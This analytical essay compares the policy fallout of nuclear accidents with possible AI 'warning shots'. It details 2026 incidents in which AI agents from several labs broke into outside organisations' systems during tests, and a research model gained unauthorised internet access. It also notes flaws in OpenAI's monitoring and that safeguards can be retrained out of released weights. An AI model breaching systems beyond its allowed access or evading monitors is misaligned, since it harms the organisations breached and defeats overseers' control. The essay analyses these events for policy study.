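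That comparison depends on which deaths one counts. Radiation has killed few people, if any, but Fukushima Prefecture has recorded more than 2,000 deaths from the strain of the disaster, many among evacuees. The abstract of the version published in 2021 keeps the finding about cold weather but leaves out the comparison with the accident.

It is also unclear how many of the deaths were due to a policy choice. Japan had just learned that one tsunami could disable several reactors at once, so it was reasonable to keep reactors offline for some time for checks and stronger defences. Only the deaths from the delay beyond that can be blamed on the decision to keep them closed. World oil and gas prices were also high in those years, which made replacement fuel more expensive.

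*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studies the government's campaigns to save electricity after the accident. Savings targets varied by region and over time, so the economists could compare changes in deaths between regions. The campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The Japan Times (2023) gives their estimate as about 7,710 early deaths a year, many among elderly people.

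This is a large number of deaths, but only about 0.6 per cent of Japan's deaths in a typical year at the time, so small errors in the comparison could change the number a great deal. In 2011 the regions around Tokyo and in the north-east had some of the strictest electricity-saving targets, and the earthquake had also hit them. It damaged coal, oil and gas plants too, so Japan would have had to save some electricity that summer even if every undamaged reactor had kept running.

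The two Japanese studies also emphasise different causes. Neidell and colleagues attribute deaths in cold weather to higher prices, while He and Tanaka find that motives other than money explain most of the electricity savings. Both could be right, since households pay bills all year and the campaigns asked for special efforts in summer. But their estimates should not simply be added together, because both concern the causes of changes in electricity use and mortality over the same years.

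In the largest estimate, Makarin and colleagues calculate that the decline in nuclear construction after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn against taking the figure literally, because they assumed that the accident caused the whole decline and that fossil fuels filled the gap, and they could not estimate how many lives fewer reactors might have saved by preventing accidents. They also found that the decline may have made nuclear power less safe, because democracies that built few new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and such plants were more likely to have accidents.

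## Is AI open to the same kind of reversal?

Several prominent people expect one accident to change the course of AI, and many of them compare such an accident to Chernobyl. Some fear that it would wreck a useful technology. Others think AI is dangerous and that governments won't control it until an accident that serious happens. They mostly mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

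### Predictions of an AI Chernobyl

In March 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that one large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could undermine public trust in AI. Voters might then demand rules so strict that American companies fell behind China's. The researchers' Just Security article, *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, recommends light oversight to prevent this. The government would test advanced models, run a central system for reporting incidents, and agree emergency plans with companies.

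The article overstates the effects of the reactor accidents. It cites a statistical analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, but Csereklyei found no detectable worldwide effect. Its figure for Chernobyl, a fall of more than 90 per cent in the chance that a country would build reactors, is also well above Csereklyei's estimate. The CNAS researchers are more accurate about public opinion, which did turn against nuclear power after 1979. They add that most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI.

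Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers a comparison with the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. He thinks AI faces a real risk of a similar moment. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, quotes him as saying that the disaster "destroyed global interest in airships", and adds that The Economist has found a similar fear among the heads of AI companies. But regular passenger flights across the Atlantic by aeroplane began two years after the fire, so airships would probably have lost most of their business anyway.

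In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls an unnamed AI chief executive saying that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because governments would then regulate. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop racing but cannot do so alone. He explained in Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, that competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. An anonymous, second-hand remark is weak evidence of what chief executives think, but the reasoning is plausible, since a company that would lose ground by slowing down alone might welcome a rule that also slows its rivals.

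Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style “Blackout”* that he was imagining an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that would bring down the financial system or power grids for a long time. Hinton thought that people could recover from it but that world leaders other than Donald Trump would take notice, though they might not even if the attack happened.

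### Four meanings of "redirect"

People who expect an accident to redirect AI may have very different outcomes in mind. The reactor accidents offer a rough parallel for each.

| Outcome | What it would mean for AI | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Companies stop making more capable models but may keep selling the ones they have | Switzerland's ten-year moratorium on new plants |
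| Limits on some uses | Governments keep AI out of certain tasks, such as controlling a power grid | California's 1976 law against new sites |
| Change of leader | Customers, money and engineers move to other firms or countries | The shift of reactor building towards China |
| New safety rules | Developers do more testing and reporting but grow as before | The United States in the ten years after Three Mile Island |

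The CNAS researchers fear a slowdown in the United States that would let another country take the lead. The unnamed chief executive wanted regulation, which could mean anything from a reporting rule to a halt.

After an AI incident, customers alone could change which firm leads by moving to a competitor, and a regulator could write safety rules for its own country. A lasting halt to training would need several governments to agree, because a company in a country that stayed out could continue.

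A halt to training would still be milder than Italy's closure of working nuclear plants, because people could keep using existing AI models. That would make a halt easier for voters to accept, but the halt would not reduce the dangers of those models.

### Three Mile Island as a model for AI

A study written in 2022 used Three Mile Island to predict how Americans would respond to an AI warning shot. It drew seven lessons.

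1. An accident can change public opinion quickly. Before this one, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards each side had about 45 per cent.
2. The size of an accident is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. Some earlier American accidents had killed people but attracted far less notice.
3. Fiction and news coverage can greatly affect the response. *The China Syndrome* was still in cinemas, and the accident took up 40 per cent of television's evening news in the first week.
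4. People react more strongly if they distrust the authorities. A spokesman for the plant's owner said there was no risk of a meltdown, and the NRC soon said that one was possible.
5. People need not understand a technology to fear it. In one poll, 36 per cent of respondents expected a mushroom-cloud explosion.
6. Campaigners achieve more with allies. American opponents of nuclear power had the support of the larger environmental and anti-weapons movements.
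7. Laws about a complicated technology may be ineffective by default, and companies may do better by regulating themselves.

The author advised people who want AI regulation to find allies and prepare detailed policies before a warning shot, and to consider releasing realistic fiction about an AI takeover. But the author spent only about 50 hours on the work and warned that one case is weak evidence. AI risk may also seem less realistic to the public than a meltdown. American politics has become more partisan since 1979, and the AI industry may have more power to block laws than the nuclear industry had.

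Europe's reactions to Chernobyl support the second lesson, and the contrast between West Germany and France supports the sixth. The study also counts the United States and Finland as successes for the anti-nuclear movement, but most American orders had stopped for other reasons, and Finland later began another reactor.

The seventh lesson overstates the success of self-regulation, because INPO could not correct Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant. The first lesson is right about public opinion, but Americans who turned against new plants mostly wanted to keep the old ones. AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued past warning signs, also considers the accident's effect modest, saying it reinforced safety rules that were already becoming stricter.

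### Why a disaster might change little

The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours an immediate halt to more capable AI, sets out eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough for governments to prevent something worse. It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. The public has to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody has to have a suitable policy ready.

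Several fairly likely conditions can add up to an unlikely event. If each of the eight had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 per cent. The real conditions are not independent, since a very large disaster would probably be vivid, sudden and unexpected all at once, so the true chance would be higher than this sum suggests. Some may also be unnecessary. The essay itself allows that people might wake up to a danger gradually.

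Hinton's power cut would easily be vivid enough if it lasted. Hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside computer security remember it. By contrast, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline down and Americans queued for petrol. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than how sophisticated the attack is.

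A greater difficulty is that people might not mainly blame AI for an incident. If a hostile state used AI to attack a power grid, people would probably direct most of their anger at that state. Developers would argue that only better AI could defend the grid next time, and many politicians would agree. An attack could therefore bring more money into AI. Reactor accidents gave the nuclear industry no such argument, because nobody thought more reactors would protect people from a meltdown.

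Blame would be clearer if a company's own model caused the harm without anyone telling it to. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called it a warning shot, although its immediate consequences were limited.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more broadly against relying on disasters to change policy. Before the COVID pandemic, some experts had warned about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident. One might have expected even a small chance that it did to end the riskiest experiments,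 but in August 2025 they were continuing largely without restriction.

That example is weaker than it looks, because nobody has shown that a laboratory was responsible. Engineers traced all three reactor accidents to particular plants within days. Governments may respond much better to an accident with a known cause.

The same website also gives an example of a shock that led to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Merkel likewise had an earlier phase-out to return to. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that people see a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. Yet *Preparing for a warning shot* finds that almost nobody is working out what to do after such a warning.

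### Seven features that affect the chance of a reversal

Some of the features that exposed nuclear power to a reversal are missing from AI, while others are stronger.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Reversal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and owners | 69 American reactors in 1979, with many owners | A handful of leading developers | More likely |
| Time and money before a return | Up to twelve years of building with no income | Quick sales, but enormous spending on data centres | More likely if investors lose confidence |
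| Licensing | Permission needed to build and to run | No such licence in the United States | Less likely |
| Shared liability | Owners help pay for one another's accidents | No equivalent | Less likely |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas and imported electricity | Rival models, older software and human labour | More likely for one model, less likely for all |
| Direct users | Customers rarely know which plant supplies them | Hundreds of millions of people | Less likely |
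| Rivalry between states | Weak in civil nuclear power | Strong between the United States and China | Less likely |

A halt to training is practical because there are few developers. CNAS (2025) found expertise in advanced AI still concentrated in "a handful of companies", so a government could reach most of the people who train frontier models with a few orders. An accident at one of these companies would also involve a large share of the industry. But the companies are rich enough to lobby hard against a halt, and their small number does not help a government control the many businesses that use their models.

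A utility waited years for any income from a reactor, whereas an AI company can start selling a model within months of training it. But the AI industry is spending heavily because it expects much larger sales. Bove reports that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised about $1 trillion for infrastructure by the time it sold shares to the public in November, but had yet to make a net profit.

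The main cost of delay is that chips become outdated. Suppose half of that $600 billion pays for chips with a useful life of five years. If they stood idle for one year, their owners would lose

$600 billion × 0.5 / 5 = $60 billion

of their value, before any interest. A halt to training would waste less, because the owners could use many of the same chips to run existing models for customers.

Investors could still react to an accident faster than any government. If they stopped lending, companies would have to cut their largest projects, as American utilities did in 1974 when capital became expensive. This is the most likely way for one incident to slow the whole industry. The effect would be hard to separate from a market fall that was coming anyway, and later writers might blame the accident for a slowdown that had other causes, as many did with Three Mile Island.

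The lack of licensing protects AI from some sudden decisions. The NRC needed no new law to stop issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island. An American official who wanted to stop a company from training a model would have no licence to withhold. Congress would have to pass a law, or the president would have to find an existing power and defend its use in court. Some of the public's anger might fade in the meantime.

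*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) repeats a common saying in the nuclear industry, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". This is partly true in the United States, where plant owners share liability through the Price-Anderson charge. No such charge applies to AI developers, so one company's accident could help its competitors, since customers who left would need another supplier. This makes a change of market leader more likely and damage to the whole industry less likely.

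Lawmakers could change this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to copy nuclear liability rules, which usually hold the operator responsible, cap what it owes and require insurance or a government guarantee. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the cap limits the payments but not the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers nuclear insurers as a model for AI, though it notes that it is hard to tell how many accidents would have happened without the insurers. If AI companies had to pay for one another's accidents, a serious accident would create a financial problem for all of them at once.

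Germany could close its reactors more easily because coal plants could supply the same electricity. A business can likewise replace one AI model with a rival's, so losing a single model would rarely be a disaster. Replacing all of them would be much harder, because companies would have to go back to older software or hire people, and this becomes more difficult as they reorganise their work around AI. France could not quickly give up reactors that made about 70 per cent of its electricity. An economy that relied on AI to a similar degree would find it just as hard to give up, which suggests that a wide reversal becomes less likely with each year of adoption.

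Direct use has a similar effect. Few households noticed when a particular reactor closed, but people who use a chatbot every day would notice at once if a government shut it down. Many would object, even if they had told a pollster they were worried about AI. They would have less reason to resist a halt to training, because it would not immediately take anything away from them. Limits on specialised uses, such as AI control of a power grid, would probably meet even less public resistance.

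Rivalry between states may be AI's strongest protection against such a reversal. Italy could close its reactors and buy electricity from France without giving a military rival an advantage. American officials see AI differently. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in a statement for the US Senate that stopping American AI progress was impossible, and that it would be a mistake because China might gain a much more powerful military. She pointed out that the underlying mathematics is available everywhere and that skilled people have spread widely.

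Hinton told Kennedy that he does not accept fear of China as a good reason for Anthropic to keep going. He would rather slow everyone down. His position is easier to defend if the US and Chinese governments both believe that AI could escape their control, since neither would then gain much by winning. But after an accident in one country, its leaders would have to trust the other country to stop too, a problem that countries giving up nuclear power never faced.

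Together, these features make a lasting halt to frontier training unlikely after a single incident, unless the harm was very great and several governments reacted together. New safety rules and a change in the leading company are much more plausible. Limits on particular uses fall in between, because they would not affect most customers, but someone would still have to write and enforce them.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

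How far a government or company can undo a mistake also depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer has released them. The developer can delete its copy and ask websites to take down theirs, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government could make possession illegal, but the police would have to find files that fit on a portable drive, some in other countries. If a released model caused a disaster, new laws could do little more than restrict later models and punish people who misused the old one.

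The developer of a hosted model has far more control. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so the company can block users, switch off a feature or return to an earlier version within hours. These steps may break some customers' products, and they cannot undo harm already done. If thieves have stolen the weights, the company faces the same problem as with a released model.

This control makes small reversals more likely and large ones less likely. A company that withdraws a faulty model the same evening can argue that it has dealt with the danger, which reduces the pressure on politicians to act. A government is also more willing to order a suspension that it can easily lift. An idle AI model is more like one of Japan's idle reactors than one of Germany's dismantled ones, because its weights do not decay and a later government could let the company run it again within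 an afternoon.

### Can slow institutions react suddenly?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than progress in the models does. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society eventually. But clinical trials, for example, take years, so faster drug discovery by AI cannot do patients much good until someone redesigns the trials.

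Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can still, occasionally, turn against it very suddenly. Stopping something can take one decision by one leader, whereas adopting it takes changes in thousands of organisations. Merkel suspended her nuclear policy three days after the earthquake in Japan, and China stopped approving new plants two days later.

Kapoor and colleagues allow for such a reversal, because they count regulation and political pushback among the obstacles to AI's effects. They also criticise people who treat the status quo as an end in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of caution that blocks a safer technology. Their account of institutions also helps to explain why so many sudden reactions fade. China, for example, was approving reactors again after 19 months, whereas Merkel's decision lasted because almost every party supported it.

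*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. This view fits a reaction against particular uses of AI better than one against AI as a whole. Countries that rejected nuclear power kept using electricity and made it in other ways. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) similarly stresses that AI covers many techniques and uses, of which chatbots are only one. After a bad accident, a government might ban AI agents from running power stations but still allow AI in translation and medical imaging.

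A halt to training would fit less well with the expectations of Kapoor and colleagues, who think highly capable models will remain widely available. They therefore put more weight on society's resilience to attacks and failures than on keeping dangerous models out of people's hands. Better-protected power grids and banks would make both Hinton's disaster and a political reversal less likely. Voters would have little reason to demand a reversal after an attack that caused only an hour's inconvenience.

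## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that, during a test of their hacking ability, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests. The response to these incidents is an early test of whether one AI incident can redirect the industry.

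By early December the incidents had led to two short pauses in training at OpenAI, tighter security and several official investigations. They had not led to a lasting halt, and investors were still putting very large sums into AI. But fewer than five months had passed, and many effects of the Three Mile Island accident took longer to appear.

### What the companies disclosed

According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported one case on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Six days later Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to report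 it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

At least two of these incidents, Google's and the one in Australia, happened before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach did not cause them. But it prompted companies to search their records. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. This is probably the breach's clearest effect, because without it the public might have learned of the other incidents much later or not at all. By contrast, nobody warned the other utilities after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

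Some of the four companies' failures had a supplier in common. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies. It said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. These cases are therefore not fully independent evidence, just as faults in two reactors from the same manufacturer would not be. It is still worrying that models from several developers attacked real organisations.

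Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happened:

3 / 141,000 ≈ 1 in 47,000 test runs.

That is a low rate per run, but at that rate a million runs would produce about 21 incidents. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three cases, and many of the runs may have given a model no chance to reach an outside system. Better security since July should also have lowered the rate.

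### How long OpenAI paused

OpenAI changed its plans several times between July and November.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped research work in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools, then restored it case by case |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra, its next major model |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
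| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 26 September | Announced a pause in training its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol |

The breach clearly caused the first of these decisions, which OpenAI made immediately afterwards. But OpenAI slowed Astra because early results suggested that it might reach "Critical", the level in the company's own safety rules for models that can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the breach.

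Both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI cited both causes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious incentive to appear prudent rather than careless, but the claim is plausible because Astra would have become skilled at hacking even without the breach.

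The trend before July suggests that something did change. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios thought that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to slow one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* on 1 September that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some of its training.

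None of this halted frontier AI development. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). More than 1,000 people in the technology industry wanted to go further and signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported.

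OpenAI paused training for a second time after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September. The company was already reviewing its agents' behaviour because of the Hugging Face breach, which may have made it more willing to stop. It resumed training five days after announcing the pause. If the second pause began on the day of the announcement, the two pauses lasted 19 days in total. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months. That comparison leaves out the largest training run, which OpenAI held back for longer, and a good deal of research on Astra.

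The effect on products was also brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 44 days after disclosing the breach. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) described Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and confirmed that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Fifty days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so the company appears to have skipped the model it withheld.

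Some of the changes will last longer than the pauses. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests, and estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run those models. It has also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, and in August it began rewriting its main safety document. These changes resemble the new equipment and procedures that the NRC required after 1979, but OpenAI can relax them whenever it likes, as Anthropic relaxed its promise to pause.

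Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the new arrangements. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported in October that, in a trial review earlier in the year, they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

### What governments did

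OpenAI decided on these pauses itself. Officials mostly asked for information, and by early December no inquiry into the breach was known to have led to a penalty.

American states reacted first. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Such a notice protects evidence for a possible lawsuit but does not start one.

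Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on homeland security, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. He accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report on the breach, and demanded internal messages and an account of its leaders' decisions by 1 October (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

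Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley argued at the hearing that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but that a clearer law would be better. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the company was at fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Such a law would make each developer pay only for its own accidents, whereas the Price-Anderson Act also makes other reactor owners contribute.

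Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that "these are our warning shots". The senators disagreed about how to respond. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents run out of control. The incidents put AI on the Senate's agenda, but rivalry with China remained an obstacle to a pause.

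Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Hawley will lose his chair, and with it control of the inquiry, in January 2027. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had not become law by early December. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races. Energy, by contrast, was a leading issue for voters in Baden-Württemberg's 2011 election.

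The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more immediate power over the companies because it can use its existing authority against unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for Congress. Its investigation began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was examining possible violations by both companies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the investigation was still widening in late October.

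A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, alleging that the breach violated the state's law on access to computers. It is asking for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but not for money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the incidents and any European victims. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

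The Commission's power to bring such cases comes from the AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, before the breach. The relevant enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, and the breach gave the Commission an early reason to use them. The Commission may not succeed, because the Act exempts research and the agents were still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales, so a company with sales of $50 billion could owe at most $1.5 billion.

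In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline. This was a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot have been a response to the breach. But it shows that a government can interrupt access to a model without a licensing system like the NRC's.

### What Americans thought

Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults on the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Another 27 per cent chose "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

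A single poll cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. That would require the same question from before July. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, and the margin on the difference between two polls of this size is

√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points.

No one can therefore be confident that the figure has risen unless an earlier poll found less than about 60 per cent saying "too fast". Even then, the incidents would be only one possible cause, since Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2025.

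The poll may have caught opinion at an unusually anxious moment, which makes the result harder to interpret. During those five days, Albanese announced the Australian incident, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways, and the company paused training and delayed a model. People were worried about more than rogue agents. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press, the pollsters' partner, that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

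The poll gives some idea of whether a politician could benefit from opposing AI. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought AI was moving too fast, and only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was handling the issue. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who chose a party were split almost evenly. Slightly less than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, so the argument that worried several senators seems to matter less to the public.

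### Money and users

Investors showed little sign of retreating. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. By then, buyers knew that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

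The offering rules out a general refusal to finance frontier AI, but it does not prove that the incidents had no effect on Anthropic's value. Suppose investors thought the breach had added a 5 per cent chance of a political reaction that would halve that value. They should then pay 2.5 per cent less for the company, or about $44 billion less at a value of $1.75 trillion. Nobody could detect a 2.5 per cent difference in a share price that moved so much in two weeks.

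Spending on data centres also continued. In late November the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to a Reuters report, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned about this borrowing because the financing was becoming opaque and share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. A later fall in investment could therefore come from ordinary financial trouble rather than an AI incident.

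More people were using AI than a year earlier. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, up from more than 800 million in October 2025. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million the year before. Usage could have dipped briefly in the summer without showing up in these yearly comparisons, but there is no sign in them that customers left either company in large numbers, even though both had disclosed break-ins by their models.

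### The same measures after Three Mile Island

By early December 2026, about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the breach. The equivalent point after the Three Mile Island accident was mid-August 1979.

| Measure | US nuclear power, August 1979 | US nuclear power, mid-1980s | AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | No new orders, after only two in 1978 | Still no orders, and many half-built plants cancelled | Record share offering and heavy borrowing |
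| Permission to build | NRC issuing no operating licences | Licensing resumed, but only with an approved emergency plan | No American licence needed, and OpenAI training again |
| Rules | Investigations under way | New rules on equipment, training and drills, and inspections by INPO | Investigations under way, and new rules inside OpenAI |
| Opinion | Opposition to a nearby plant at 60 per cent, up from 45 in 1976 | Most people against new plants | 64 per cent say "too fast", but the change is unknown |

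The two incidents may not explain the difference in investment. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, while investors were putting large sums into AI well before July 2026. Both trends continued after the incidents. A fairer comparison would need an accident around 1973, when reactor orders peaked. Utilities might have kept ordering after such an accident too.

The two cases also differ in who decides whether work can go ahead. The NRC could keep finished plants idle, whereas OpenAI itself chose when to stop, which work to exempt and when to start again.

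The incidents also did much less damage to the companies responsible than Three Mile Island did to its owner, which lost a reactor. OpenAI still had its models after the breach, and within weeks it was selling a better one. Hugging Face and the other victims suffered intrusions, but nobody had to leave home, and few people outside those organisations had any reason to change their plans. The limited harm partly explains the mild reaction, so an attack that cut off electricity or killed people would probably provoke a stronger one.

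The apparent difference in rules may only reflect how little time has passed. In August 1979 the Kemeny Commission had not yet reported, INPO did not exist and the NRC had written few of its new requirements. Officials investigating AI companies in December 2026 were at a similarly early stage, and the cases now open could still lead to fines, court orders or new laws.

Public opinion may also take longer to change. After Three Mile Island, the majority against building more plants became firm only in the early 1980s. Researchers could use the September poll as a baseline for AI and repeat its question in 2027 to see whether opinion has changed.

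Waiting several years is less likely to change conclusions about the companies' own behaviour, because AI developers work much faster than utilities did. A reactor begun in the 1970s could take twelve years to build, so five months was only about 3 per cent of a project. OpenAI released two new flagship models in the same length of time. If the breach were going to make it abandon frontier development, there would probably have been some sign by November. Legislatures have not sped up as much. The Kemeny Commission reported seven months after the accident. The equivalent date for the breach is late February 2027, when the new Congress will have been sitting for less than two months.

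## Could AI developers build an institute like INPO?

AI developers could set up an institute to inspect one another, and three of the largest were reportedly planning their own standards body in September 2026. But the AI industry mostly lacks the conditions under which INPO developed.

### INPO's conditions in the AI industry

| Condition | US nuclear utilities in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
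|---|---|---|
| Shared penalty for one firm's failure | New rules and hostile voters for every owner | Weak so far |
| Little competition | Mostly local monopolies | Fierce competition for customers, investors and engineers |
| Regulator able to close plants | The NRC, under published rules | Government has blocked models, but case by case |
| Insurers who use the ratings | A poor rating raised premiums | No ratings to use |
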